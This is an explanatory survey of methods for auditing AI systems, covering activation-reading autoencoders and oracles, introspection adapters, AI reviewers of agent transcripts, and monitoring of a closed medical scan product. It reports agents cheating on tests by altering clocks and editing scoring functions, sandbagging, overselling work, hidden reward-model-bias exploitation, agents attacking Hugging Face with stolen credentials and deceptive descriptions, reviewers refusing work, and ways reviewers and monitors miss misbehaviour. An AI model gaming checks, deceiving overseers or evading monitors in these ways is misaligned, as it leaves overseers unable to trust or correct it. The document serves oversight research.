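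Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

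The researchers also checked whether the explanations describe something the model uses. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the explanation to mouse references, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended its line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation captured the planned rhyme, but an experiment on one couplet does not show that explanations are accurate in general.

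A harder test was the auditing game Anthropic's investigator agent had played in 2025. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. To win, an auditor had to discover that the target was knowingly exploiting reward-model errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, an auditing agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

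The autoencoder's own training text did not include the invented documents, so it was not simply repeating them. But it mainly helped the agent connect behaviours the agent had already seen, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours found. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through picked up individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

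Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to Taboo models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They recovered the secret word for most of the models by putting into words the difference between each model's activations and those of its original. Training the autoencoder further on such differences improved the results on models it had not seen.

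These autoencoders need a lot of computing power, which limits how widely they can be used. For a model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The autoencoders also generate about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read.

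### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Petri's measurements of test awareness count only suspicions that a model puts into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not express. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grading model check whether any explanation referred to a test. If even one did, they marked the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

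By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. It never voiced suspicion in the destructive-actions test. Anthropic found signs of awareness in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on them. Anthropic's internal coding sessions are a closer comparison for SWE-bench. The method flagged 2 of 50, and both were discussions about designing evaluations. The gap between tests and real use is therefore unlikely to be due only to a grader that flags too many transcripts.

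Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. When they pushed the model's activations towards those produced by a statement that it was being tested, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they pushed the other way. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real use. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although some differences were small enough to be noise.

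The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. The rule of marking a transcript as aware based on any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary, and it can miss cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. Recognising a benchmark also does not necessarily change what a model does. One explanation that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format", which may reflect familiarity with the format more than suspicion about the purpose.

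### Introspection adapters

A third method changes the target model so that it describes its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues published it in *Introspection Adapters* in April 2026. They fine-tuned copies of a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to have known behaviours. Their full collection has 682 copies in eight categories. Some have harmless quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation, while others have backdoors, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling.

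Each copy came with a first-person description of its behaviour. The researchers then trained one LoRA adapter across many copies, so that a copy with the adapter attached would give its own description when asked about unusual behaviour. For a question x and a correct description y, training minimised the average of:

−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

M stands for the base model's weights, Δᵢ for the changes that gave copy i its behaviour, and A for the adapter. Only A changes during this training. Because the same A has to work on every copy, it cannot succeed by memorising one answer.

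The adapter still invented behaviours, so the researchers added a second stage of training to make it prefer accurate reports. They attached it to copies they had held back and had a language model score its reports from 1 to 10. They then paired reports scoring at least 7 with reports scoring at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to favour the higher-scoring one. They also used pairs that contrasted a copy's true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

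On AuditBench, an investigator using an adapter trained on six of the eight categories succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead over the next-best tool is uncertain because the 53% probably predates the correction of AuditBench's training data, after which the best prompting tool scored 58.0%. Its lead over the white-box tools looks more secure. The adapter also described the hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time on 50 of the 56 models.

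The adapter had mixed success on other targets. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. A system that condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs, although the reports never mentioned the cipher. On a Llama version of the model that exploits reward-model biases, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never reported the motive behind them. Anthropic's autoencoder, by contrast, helped to find the motive but not more of the behaviours.

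Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on the two sandbagging models from the UK auditing game. With the adapter attached, these models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. A single report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. Even with the adapter, neither of the two models correctly described how it sandbagged.

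False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to make it report some of them anyway, especially when the model is the unmodified base. AuditBench does not penalise these reports. The method also works only on models that share the adapter's base. It may suit a company that hosts many customised versions of one model, since building the adapter takes a lot of resources but applying it to another version takes few.

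### Invented detail and borrowed text

Jakkli and colleagues tested the published activation oracles on models solving ordinary reasoning problems. They judged 49.4% of the answers too generic to be useful, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer described the target model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned eggs laid by hens.

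Even correct answers can mislead, because most of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues call this *text inversion*. An auditor who already has the transcript gains nothing from it. To test for it, they gave the target a logic puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact. They then gave the oracle activations from words that were the same in both versions, so that only the earlier context differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact.

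Another experiment changed a mistake earlier in the target's reasoning but kept the words at the point of inspection the same. The oracle correctly updated its answer in 8 of 15 cases, but every time it repeated a keyword from just before that point. An oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge. On questions about topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid, an oracle did as well or better when it was given no activations.

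In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these problems with better training data. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the target's activations on the first part. This, along with reading several layers at once and other changes, raised the oracle's score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. More specific answers also gave the oracle more opportunities to be wrong, and the researchers say it still frequently invents details.

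Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of the earlier negative results. Jakkli and colleagues had found that oracles were close to chance at detecting whether a user's opinion had influenced an answer. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83, because the oracle nearly always answered "No" but gave "Yes" a higher probability when that was correct. This does not fully explain the disagreement, since Jakkli and colleagues had also reported AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60. But their test used only 20 prompts, so a larger one might have given a different result.

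Autoencoders invent details as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. The false claims were usually close to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. An auditor can check claims about a passage by reading it, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

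*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs the source text from an activation, then gives that text to a separate question-answering model that cannot see the activation. A person can read the reconstructed text to see where an answer came from. Compared with the strongest earlier method, the system recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the detail. Because its goal is, in effect, to recover the source text, it should help show what a model has read, but it offers less to an auditor looking for something the text does not contain.

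### What the reconstruction score leaves out

An autoencoder's explanation scores well if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A wrong description can also identify it if the verbalizer and reconstructor use that description consistently. For example, if they always used "Paris" for activations about Rome, the reconstructor would rebuild those activations very accurately from a false explanation.

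*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows that such private codes can arise. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the content of every activation, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. Two natural changes to the training did not fix this. The paper proposes training the target model as well, so that simple classifiers can detect known facts in its activations and provide an independent check.

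Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders and found little evidence of them. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. These tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording, but not the kind in the "Paris" example, because a false claim is still false after translation. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, which is more relevant to that kind of code, but the effect held only on average and was too noisy to verify individual claims.

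An explanation can also be accurate and still omit what an auditor needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure to choose a particular answer, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. Sood then used a simple classifier to test whether three facts could be recovered from the autoencoders' explanations. The classifier identified the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUC of at least 0.81 where this could be measured. Its AUC for whether the pressure had changed the answer was no higher than 0.601.

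A probe trained on the same vectors did better, so the activations did contain some of the missing information. Sood then added a sentence to each explanation that correctly stated whether the model had been swayed. This helped the reconstructor no more than a false sentence did, so training had not rewarded the verbalizer for including the information. The measurements of test awareness have the same gap, because an explanation may show that a model recognised a test without showing whether this changed its behaviour.

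Sood also found a problem with the common practice of using language models to grade explanations in this research. He planted a distinctive word in every explanation from a swayed model and in none of the others. The grading model failed to use this clue, so an explanation in which it finds no evidence may still contain some.

### How confident a reader should be

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often give an answer even when they have little basis for it. With a useful confidence score, an auditor could at least decide which answers to check first. Ideally the score would also be *calibrated*, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of producing such a score, using 6,000 Taboo samples for each of four oracles.

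Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. *Forced choice*, in which the researchers gave the oracle the 20 possible secret words and compared the probability it assigned to each, worked much better. The AUCs in the table measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

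| Oracle's base model | Correct when answering freely | Correct with forced choice | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of forced-choice confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.959 |

The oracles evidently had more information than their free answers showed. Many wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which forced choice rules out. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of 20 candidates to offer. Torrielli and colleagues recommend then asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and using the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. When Bauer and colleagues tried a similar filter with ten samples, keeping only answers on which at least 80% of the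 samples agreed, accuracy on Taboo rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

Agreement cannot correct for reading activations from the wrong layer. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle found the secret word in 41% of cases when it read activations three-quarters of the way through the target's layers, but in 6% when it read them halfway through. The best depth differed between models, and Torrielli and colleagues could choose it because they knew the secret words. An auditor would need similar models with known secrets to choose the depth.

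### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model it will inspect can make it worse at finding that model's secret. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on those models' activations. For models trained only on Taboo conversations and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model recovered the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word, and to 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word.

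The blind spot was largely specific to the word. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" could still often find "moon", even in a model hiding both. Probes showed that the oracle still contained information about the missing word, and removing its training changes from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability it gave to the correct word. The oracle had apparently learned to ignore a concept that was always present in its training activations. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

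Introspection adapters showed a similar weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours, which models reported in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it throughout that training. The problem may not affect every method equally, since the autoencoder in Anthropic's auditing game started as a copy of the model under inspection and still helped to expose that model's motive. It is safer to train oracles and adapters on a version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour, but an auditor may not have one or may not know when the behaviour began.

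## AI reviewers that read the logs of AI agents

Questioning a model or reading its activations requires access to the model. Someone who investigates an AI agent after the event may have only its *transcript*, which logs its messages, the commands it ran, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. A single transcript can run to millions of tokens, so companies and outside evaluators have language models read transcripts first.

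Such a model, called a *reviewer*, follows a *rubric*, a written definition of the misbehaviour with instructions for recognising it. The reviewer gives each transcript a verdict or a suspicion score, and people then read the transcripts that score above a chosen threshold.

Writing the rubric is much of the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, examines how often coding agents oversell their work, for example by reporting that tests passed when they had never run them. Under its rubric, the reviewer lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence of each one in the transcript, and decides whether the claim would mislead a reasonable user. The rubric also includes borderline cases. In one, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. This counts as overselling, but not as severe, because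 the user could check the menu at a glance.

Zhang tried the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read the ones the reviewer rated severe, and revised the rubric's wording. As *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes, a second model then wrote the strongest case against each severe verdict and decided whether the verdict should stand. Disagreements between the two models led to further revisions.

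### METR's labelled transcripts

If an agent cheats on a test or deliberately does badly, the result doesn't measure its ability. METR (2025), a research group that measures what advanced models can do, had been using reviewers to catch both problems but had no labelled transcripts to check them against. It therefore assembled MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research.

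The examples of cheating, or reward hacking, are real cases from METR's existing transcripts. METR searched for anomalous scores and for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and people reviewed every case before it went into the dataset. The search and review produced 103 transcripts in which a model had bypassed or ignored a task's rules on its own initiative. One agent, whose task was to make a training script run faster, skipped the training and submitted the original model as its result.

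METR found some agents that gave up early but no clear natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, for example by making deliberate mistakes or refusing certain tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model change phrases like "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". There are 1,505 of these prompted transcripts, and people confirmed that another 1,014 transcripts were harmless. Nobody checked the remaining 8,229, which METR presumes are harmless but did not use to test reviewers.

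METR used software to split each transcript into chunks and put the first five messages at the start of every chunk, so that the AI reviewer knew the task. The reviewer then gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best reviewers caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging.

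The cheating figure is based on few examples, and the sandbagging figure is based on artificial ones. A model that writes in its reasoning that it wants to sabotage a task is easy to catch. When METR withheld the reasoning from the reviewer, detection of sandbagging got noticeably worse, but detection of cheating barely changed, probably because cheating usually shows up in the agent's code. METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch real sandbagging, since a model that sandbags well may look like a weaker model, as Cedar did in the UK auditing game.

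Reviewers also missed some obvious cases. One agent had to make a program run faster, but instead it altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the true time. The agent described the change in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

### The 2026 rerun

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with two of the original reviewers (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all of the cheating and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every reviewer caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited a scoring function to always give itself a passing grade, and had explained this in its reasoning.

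It is hard to tell how much of the improvement on cheating comes from better models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a 98% detection rate for GPT-5, which METR had already tested. METR has released only 7,179 of MALT's transcripts, so the two studies may have used different examples. There are so few cases of cheating that a difference in examples alone could shift the rate by several percentage points.

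Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a different prompt, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Zhang's study supports their suspicion, because it used Opus 5 as its reviewer with a different rubric. Anyone who automates this kind of review still has to make sure that the software does not record a refusal as a clean result.

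Agent transcripts also seem harder to judge than shorter material. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines several collections of reward hacking examples, found that its four strongest reviewers were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of tool use, than on its other open-ended sources. A reviewer's score on short examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge an agent that works for hours.

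### Estimating how common a problem is

Hall and Thompson conclude that reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the ones they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. For example, suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, 2% of which contain cheating, and uses a reviewer with METR's error rates. The reviewer would flag 1,740 of the 2,000 transcripts that contain cheating and 4,900 of the 98,000 that don't, so only about 26% of the 6,640 flagged transcripts would contain cheating.

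The staff can estimate how common cheating is by reading a random sample of the alarms. If 79 of 300 sampled alarms are real, they can infer that about 1,750 of all the alarms are real. Dividing by the reviewer's true-positive rate of 87% accounts for the cases it missed and gives about 2,000, or 2% of all transcripts. With a sample of this size, the estimate would usually fall between 1.6% and 2.4%.

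The staff would have to read all 6,640 flagged transcripts to find the individual cases, and they would still miss 260. They could lower the threshold, but each percentage point added to the false-positive rate would produce 980 more false alarms. Even if one point were enough to catch all 260, they would read almost four false alarms for each new case. In practice, they would still miss some cases. METR noticed that its reviewers rarely used the middle of the scale, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The transcript with the altered clock scored 0, so catching it would require flagging every transcript.

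OpenTools describes the rerun similarly, with three false alarms for every two real catches. At a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would arise if 3% to 5% of transcripts contained misbehaviour.

The company could also estimate the rate without reading any transcripts, if it knew the reviewer's error rates:

share that are bad = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the estimated share of bad transcripts is (6.64% − 5%) / (87% − 5%), or 2%. But if the false-positive rate on the company's own transcripts were 6%, the same number of alarms would imply that only 0.8% were bad. Reading a sample of alarms avoids this problem, but the estimate still depends on the true-positive rate from the labelled set. To check whether the reviewer misses more than that rate predicts, staff would have to read thousands of unflagged transcripts, because only about 1 in 360 is bad.

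Zhang ran a reviewer on real coding sessions. It flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset. In 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, it flagged the agent for seriously weakening the checks on its work without the user's permission. A false-positive rate of 5% would have produced more flags than this from harmless sessions alone. On Transluce's own sessions, the same reviewer found rates of 0.1% and 0.0%, which suggests that few of its severe verdicts were false alarms, at least on those sessions. The rates could still be too low because they exclude any cases the reviewer missed.

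### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the researchers could not question it and had to work from the records.

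METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed other agents. OpenAI raised the reviewing agents' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR used roughly $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse the transcripts and messages.

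This was harder than scoring each transcript, because the researchers wanted to know what had happened, in what order and why, and much of that depended on how the agents affected one another. More generally, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a reviewer that reads one transcript at a time misses failures that are visible only across several. METR relied heavily on tracing which agents wrote and read which messages.

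The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could, but short extracts from a transcript made little sense without much context. They often had to rely on the agents' accounts of what had happened, and they expect that their report contains errors they did not find.

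METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent running the same model to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents.

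Anthropic found a related weakness in September 2026, when it tested its reviewers on transcripts of past incidents. In one, a Claude model had attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. A reviewer that read the model's reasoning accepted this claim and would not have flagged the transcript. METR's tests on MALT showed that written reasoning can help a reviewer recognise sandbagging, but it also gives the reviewer the model's justification for its actions.

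Another problem was that the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, was partly reviewing its own conduct, since about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running the same model. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident that METR would have noticed. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company.

To check whether it had the relevant transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This finding is more secure than the anecdotes about what particular agents were thinking, because analysis agents selected and summarised many of those anecdotes. METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely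 infeasible in six days without AI.

### Narrowing the search

At around $300 per transcript, reviewing the whole output of a large AI company would be too expensive, so reviewers usually need a cheaper filter to select transcripts first. Anthropic used one when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. In its first search, an AI agent went through about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found this group only while collecting material to share with METR.

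It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding them again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show how often such a scan misses one.

A model can also filter within a transcript, choosing excerpts for another model to judge. *RH-Detect* found that this could preserve the stronger model's performance, but that results fell when a weaker model chose the excerpts. This limits the savings, because the model choosing the excerpts also has to be good at recognising misbehaviour.

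## Checking medical AI products without seeing inside them

An AI agent's transcript shows at least some of the steps that led to a result, whereas scan-reading software usually gives a hospital only the result. One commercial product for detecting *intracranial haemorrhage*, or bleeding inside the skull, gives a yes-or-no result and marks the suspicious slices of the scan. Its maker has not disclosed the network's design or training data. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes every FDA-cleared radiology AI in clinical use as a black box. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the same Stanford laboratory.

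A developer can estimate the uncertainty in its model's output for a scan, for example by training several variants of the network and measuring how often they disagree. Such methods need the training data, the weights or the network's intermediate outputs, none of which are available to a hospital using a closed product.

The hospital may have results from tests the maker ran before sale, but these can be too flattering. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, warn that test data often resemble the training data too closely, for example because both came from the same health system. The three FDA statisticians also describe a problem with products that reject poor-quality images before analysing them. Some rejected images may be good pictures of difficult cases, so a product that rejects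 more of them can appear more accurate. They suggest counting every rejection as an error:

worst-case true-positive rate = cases found / (cases found + cases missed + cases rejected)

If a product finds 80 of 100 diseased patients, misses 5 and rejects the images of the other 15, its true-positive rate is 94% excluding the rejected images and 80% counting them as misses.

### Why radiologists' labels are not enough

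The most direct check is to compare the product's answers with those of radiologists. This takes radiologists' time, so hospitals usually check only a small sample, some time after the scans. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, such comparisons are better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate of the true-positive rate when the disease is rare. Suppose 5% of head scans show a bleed and a product finds 60% of bleeds. An audit of 1,000 scans would include only about 50 bleeds, and the measured rate could easily range from 46% to 74%, so the hospital could miss a serious decline between one audit and the next.

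Asking radiologists to mark each of the product's answers as right or wrong would produce more labels, but *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) argues that the extra clicks would use up the time the product is meant to save, and that individual radiologists' judgements vary. Language models can now extract diagnoses from written radiology reports, which takes much less work. But the report exists only after the radiologist has finished with the scan, and if the radiologist and the product both missed a bleed, the comparison would count the product as correct.

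Some products may eventually work without a radiologist, which would remove even this comparison. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article on proposals for the UK, suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had called normal. It argues that incident reports would probably not be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

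### Five networks that check a commercial product

Stanford's *Ensembled Monitoring Model*, or EMM, gives a second opinion on each scan while the radiologist is reading it. The inspector is a group of five neural networks that Fang and colleagues trained to do the same job as the product. Each network judges the scan separately, and the software counts how many agree with the product. The count determines whether the radiologist should have more, less or about the same confidence in the product's answer as usual:

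| Product's answer | More confidence | About the same | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 networks agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

The researchers chose these thresholds with advice from radiologists, based on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. Another hospital or product would probably need different thresholds.

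The five networks have different designs, and all were trained on 18,370 head scans from a public competition, about 41% of which showed a bleed. The researchers then tested the system on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed. The table shows the results for the commercial product.

| Product's answer | Networks that agreed | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
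| Bleed | All 5 | 632 | 21 | 3.2% |
| Bleed | Fewer than 5 | 151 | 39 | 20.5% |
| No bleed | All 5 | 847 | 117 | 12.1% |
| No bleed | Fewer than 5 | 697 | 415 | 37.3% |
| **Either** | **All 5** | **1,479** | **138** | **8.5%** |
| **Either** | **Fewer than 5** | **848** | **454** | **34.9%** |

Agreement is informative, since the product was wrong about four times as often when at least one network disagreed with it. But no network disagreed on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. Of the 592 errors, 532 were missed bleeds, which amounts to 40% of the 1,315 bleeds in the test. The other 60 were false alarms among the 1,604 scans without a bleed.

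A hospital building its own version would need to know how many networks and scans are enough. Fang and colleagues measured how well ensembles of one to five networks caught the product's errors. Performance generally improved up to four networks. A fifth made little difference on one of their two measures but still helped on the other. More training scans also helped, though the gains began to level off at around 10,000. In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues put this point lower, at about a quarter of the full set, or 4,600 scans.

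Larger networks and more training data did not always improve results. When the researchers resampled the test scans so that only 5% showed a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans did best. They suspect the large networks had adapted too closely to training data in which bleeds were common.

### Errors that all the networks share

An ensemble is most useful when its members make unrelated mistakes. All five networks missed 117 (22%) of the 532 bleeds that the product missed. If the mistakes were unrelated, each network would have to miss about 74% of all bleeds for this to happen. But each network found at least 632 of the 1,315 bleeds, which means it missed at most 52%, so the networks' mistakes must be strongly related to the product's.

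The scans themselves are probably the main reason. Most of the bleeds that every model missed were extremely faint, and most of the models' shared false alarms came from features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits or tumours. In a closer study of 281 scans, bleed size was the strongest predictor of full agreement when a bleed was present. The networks are therefore best at confirming large bleeds, which a radiologist is unlikely to miss.

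Shared training data could make the overlap worse. The researchers do not know whether the commercial product trained on the same public scans as their networks, although the licence for those scans forbids commercial use. With a second, open-source detector, they could prevent any sharing of training data by giving half of the scans to the detector and the other half to the networks.

A shared error can be worse than having no monitor, because the radiologist sees full agreement and may check the scan less carefully. Fang and colleagues suggest training future versions on artificial scans of difficult cases. This might reduce shared errors but would not eliminate them, because some bleeds may be barely visible on the scan. The brief also reports that the system's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data.

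### Why the benefit depends on how common bleeds are

Bleeds are much rarer in ordinary practice than in the test. At Stanford in the second half of 2024, they appeared on 35% of inpatient head scans and 6.5% of those from the emergency department. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled their scans to simulate lower rates of bleeds. They compared the gain in accuracy from having radiologists review the "less confidence" cases with the share of scans that would be reviewed needlessly because the product was already right.

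| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" answers: accuracy gain | "Bleed" answers: needless reviews | "No bleed" answers: accuracy gain | "No bleed" answers: needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, nearly all of the product's "no bleed" answers are correct, so the monitor has few errors left to find. The number of needless reviews stays about the same or rises slightly. However, a larger share of the product's "bleed" answers are wrong. At a bleed rate of 5%, its error rates imply that fewer than half of those answers are right, so a warning about one of them is much more useful.

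Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" answers are worthwhile only when 30% of scans show a bleed. This may be too pessimistic, because comparing the two percentages directly treats a missed bleed as no worse than a needless review. If 5% of scans show a bleed, their figures imply that the warnings would catch about 4 missed bleeds per 1,000 scans and prompt 14 needless reviews, which many hospitals might accept.

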